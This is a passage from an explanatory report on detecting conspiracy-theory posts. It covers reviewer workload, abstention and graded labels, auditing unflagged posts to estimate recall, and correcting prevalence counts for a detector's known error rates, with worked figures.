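The queue also has to be small enough for the available reviewers to keep up with. If they can read only 400 of the 600 posts a day, 1,400 posts will be waiting after a week, which is three and a half days' work. A sudden rumour makes this worse because it adds posts when the team most needs quick answers.

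Kath and colleagues describe a common way to reduce the load, in which a fast, small model checks everything and a large language model handles unclear cases, such as sarcasm. The large model can also summarise long threads for human reviewers. Adding the large model helps if it makes different mistakes from the small one, but a summary that leaves out the punchline of a joke could mislead the reviewer too. Schlicht and colleagues advise against using detectors to filter content without human supervision, because the task is hard and the models may be biased.

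### Leaving a post undecided

Some posts remain unclear even after a person has read them. For example, a reviewer who sees only the post about what the council "has done to this town" cannot tell what the writer means. Abstention means recording such a post as undecided instead of forcing a yes or no. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* recommends abstention when the data offer too little support for an answer.

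When some posts are undecided, a monitoring group can report prevalence as a range, since a single figure would hide the uncertainty. In PsyCoMark, the prevalence would be 35.3 per cent if none of the "Can't tell" texts that Marhoefer and colleagues report were counted, and 53.4 per cent if all of them were.

Abstention is less useful to a platform, because an undecided post still has to be either visible or hidden. It can also make a detector look better than it is. A detector that abstained on every difficult post could have a precision close to 100 per cent and still be of little help, so its developers should always report the share of posts it classified.

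Graded labels keep more information than a third category. Annotators could record whether a post only hints at a plot, suggests one as a possibility or asserts it, and each user of the data could then decide which grades to count as conspiracy theories. La Rocca and colleagues propose something similar for videos, giving each one several labels so that a conspiracy theory could be marked as present without being the main subject. They found religious videos especially hard to fit into two classes, since doctrine and conspiracy theory can overlap.

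Graded labels also help to separate two reasons for a score of 0.5. The detector may lack information, such as what "sleepy tea" refers to, in which case a reviewer who knows the rumour can settle the matter. Or the post itself may be ambiguous, so that careful readers would split evenly over it and a single reviewer's decision would depend on who that reviewer was. However, graded labels take more work, and annotators can disagree about the grades too.

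### Auditing what nobody flagged

Reviewers who read only flagged posts can find false positives but not false negatives. To estimate recall, a team also has to read some of the posts that the detector did not flag. Ideally, the reviewers don't know which posts were flagged. Schneider and colleagues mixed flagged and unflagged posts in random order for this reason.

Missed posts are hard to estimate from a small sample because they are rare. In the review example, 101 of the 9,300 posts below the lower threshold are conspiratorial, or about 1.1 per cent. A random sample of 100 would contain none of them about a third of the time, and the team might conclude that it was missing nothing. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 11, from which the team could estimate that it had missed between about 50 and 180 posts in total.

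Schlicht and colleagues ran this kind of audit on the search method that selected tweets for their dataset. They read 100 discarded tweets for each of three diseases and found one conspiratorial tweet about Ebola, three about Zika and six about monkeypox.

From the single Ebola tweet, they estimated that the search had found 23.8 per cent of all the conspiratorial Ebola tweets in the collection, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.4 to 63.8 per cent. The estimates for Zika and monkeypox were 5.0 and 6.7 per cent, both with upper limits of about 13 per cent. Even with such small samples, the audit shows that the search missed most of the conspiratorial tweets about Zika and monkeypox.

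A team can estimate the number of misses more precisely from the same amount of reading if it samples more heavily just below the threshold, where most misses are likely to be. It might read one in ten of the posts with scores between 0.05 and 0.2 and one in a hundred of those with lower scores, then multiply the misses it finds by 10 and by 100 respectively. The sample of lower-scoring posts still needs to be large enough, because each miss found there adds 100 to the estimate.

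### Correcting a count for known errors

A researcher who wants to know how common conspiracy theories are doesn't need to identify every one. If the detector's recall and false positive rate (FPR) are known, the total can be corrected. The flagged share consists of the conspiratorial posts that the detector finds and the harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

flagged share = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × FPR

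Solving this for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share − FPR) ÷ (recall − FPR)

If Llama 3.3 70B flagged 32 per cent of a collection, with the same recall (85.2 per cent) and false positive rate (29.2 per cent) as on YouNICon, the estimated prevalence would be (32 − 29.2) / (85.2 − 29.2), or 5 per cent. The uncorrected figure of 32 per cent is more than six times the corrected estimate.

The same method lowers the estimate for the 12 Reddit forums that Diab and colleagues studied from about 30 per cent to about 27 per cent. The earlier figure was based on the assumption that precision stays the same when prevalence changes. The new one is calculated from the flagged share of 31.3 per cent and the classifier's false positive rate in the labelled sample, which was about 15.6 per cent.

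The formula is very sensitive to the false positive rate when conspiracy theories are rare and the detector makes many false positives. In the Llama example, if the false positive rate were actually 28 per cent instead of 29.2, the estimate would rise from 5 to 7 per cent, and if it were 31 per cent, the estimate would fall to less than 2 per cent. Measuring the rate that precisely would take thousands of labelled harmless posts. A detector with a high threshold and few false positives gives a steadier estimate, even if it misses many conspiracy posts, as long as the team knows roughly what share it misses.

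The formula can give a meaningless result if the error rates come from a different collection. The models flagged 1.6 per cent of the randomly sampled YouTube videos. Using that figure with Llama's error rates from YouNICon gives a prevalence of −49 per cent. A negative prevalence is obviously wrong, but a smaller mismatch would produce a wrong number that looks believable. A team should therefore measure both error rates again on posts from the collection it wants to count.
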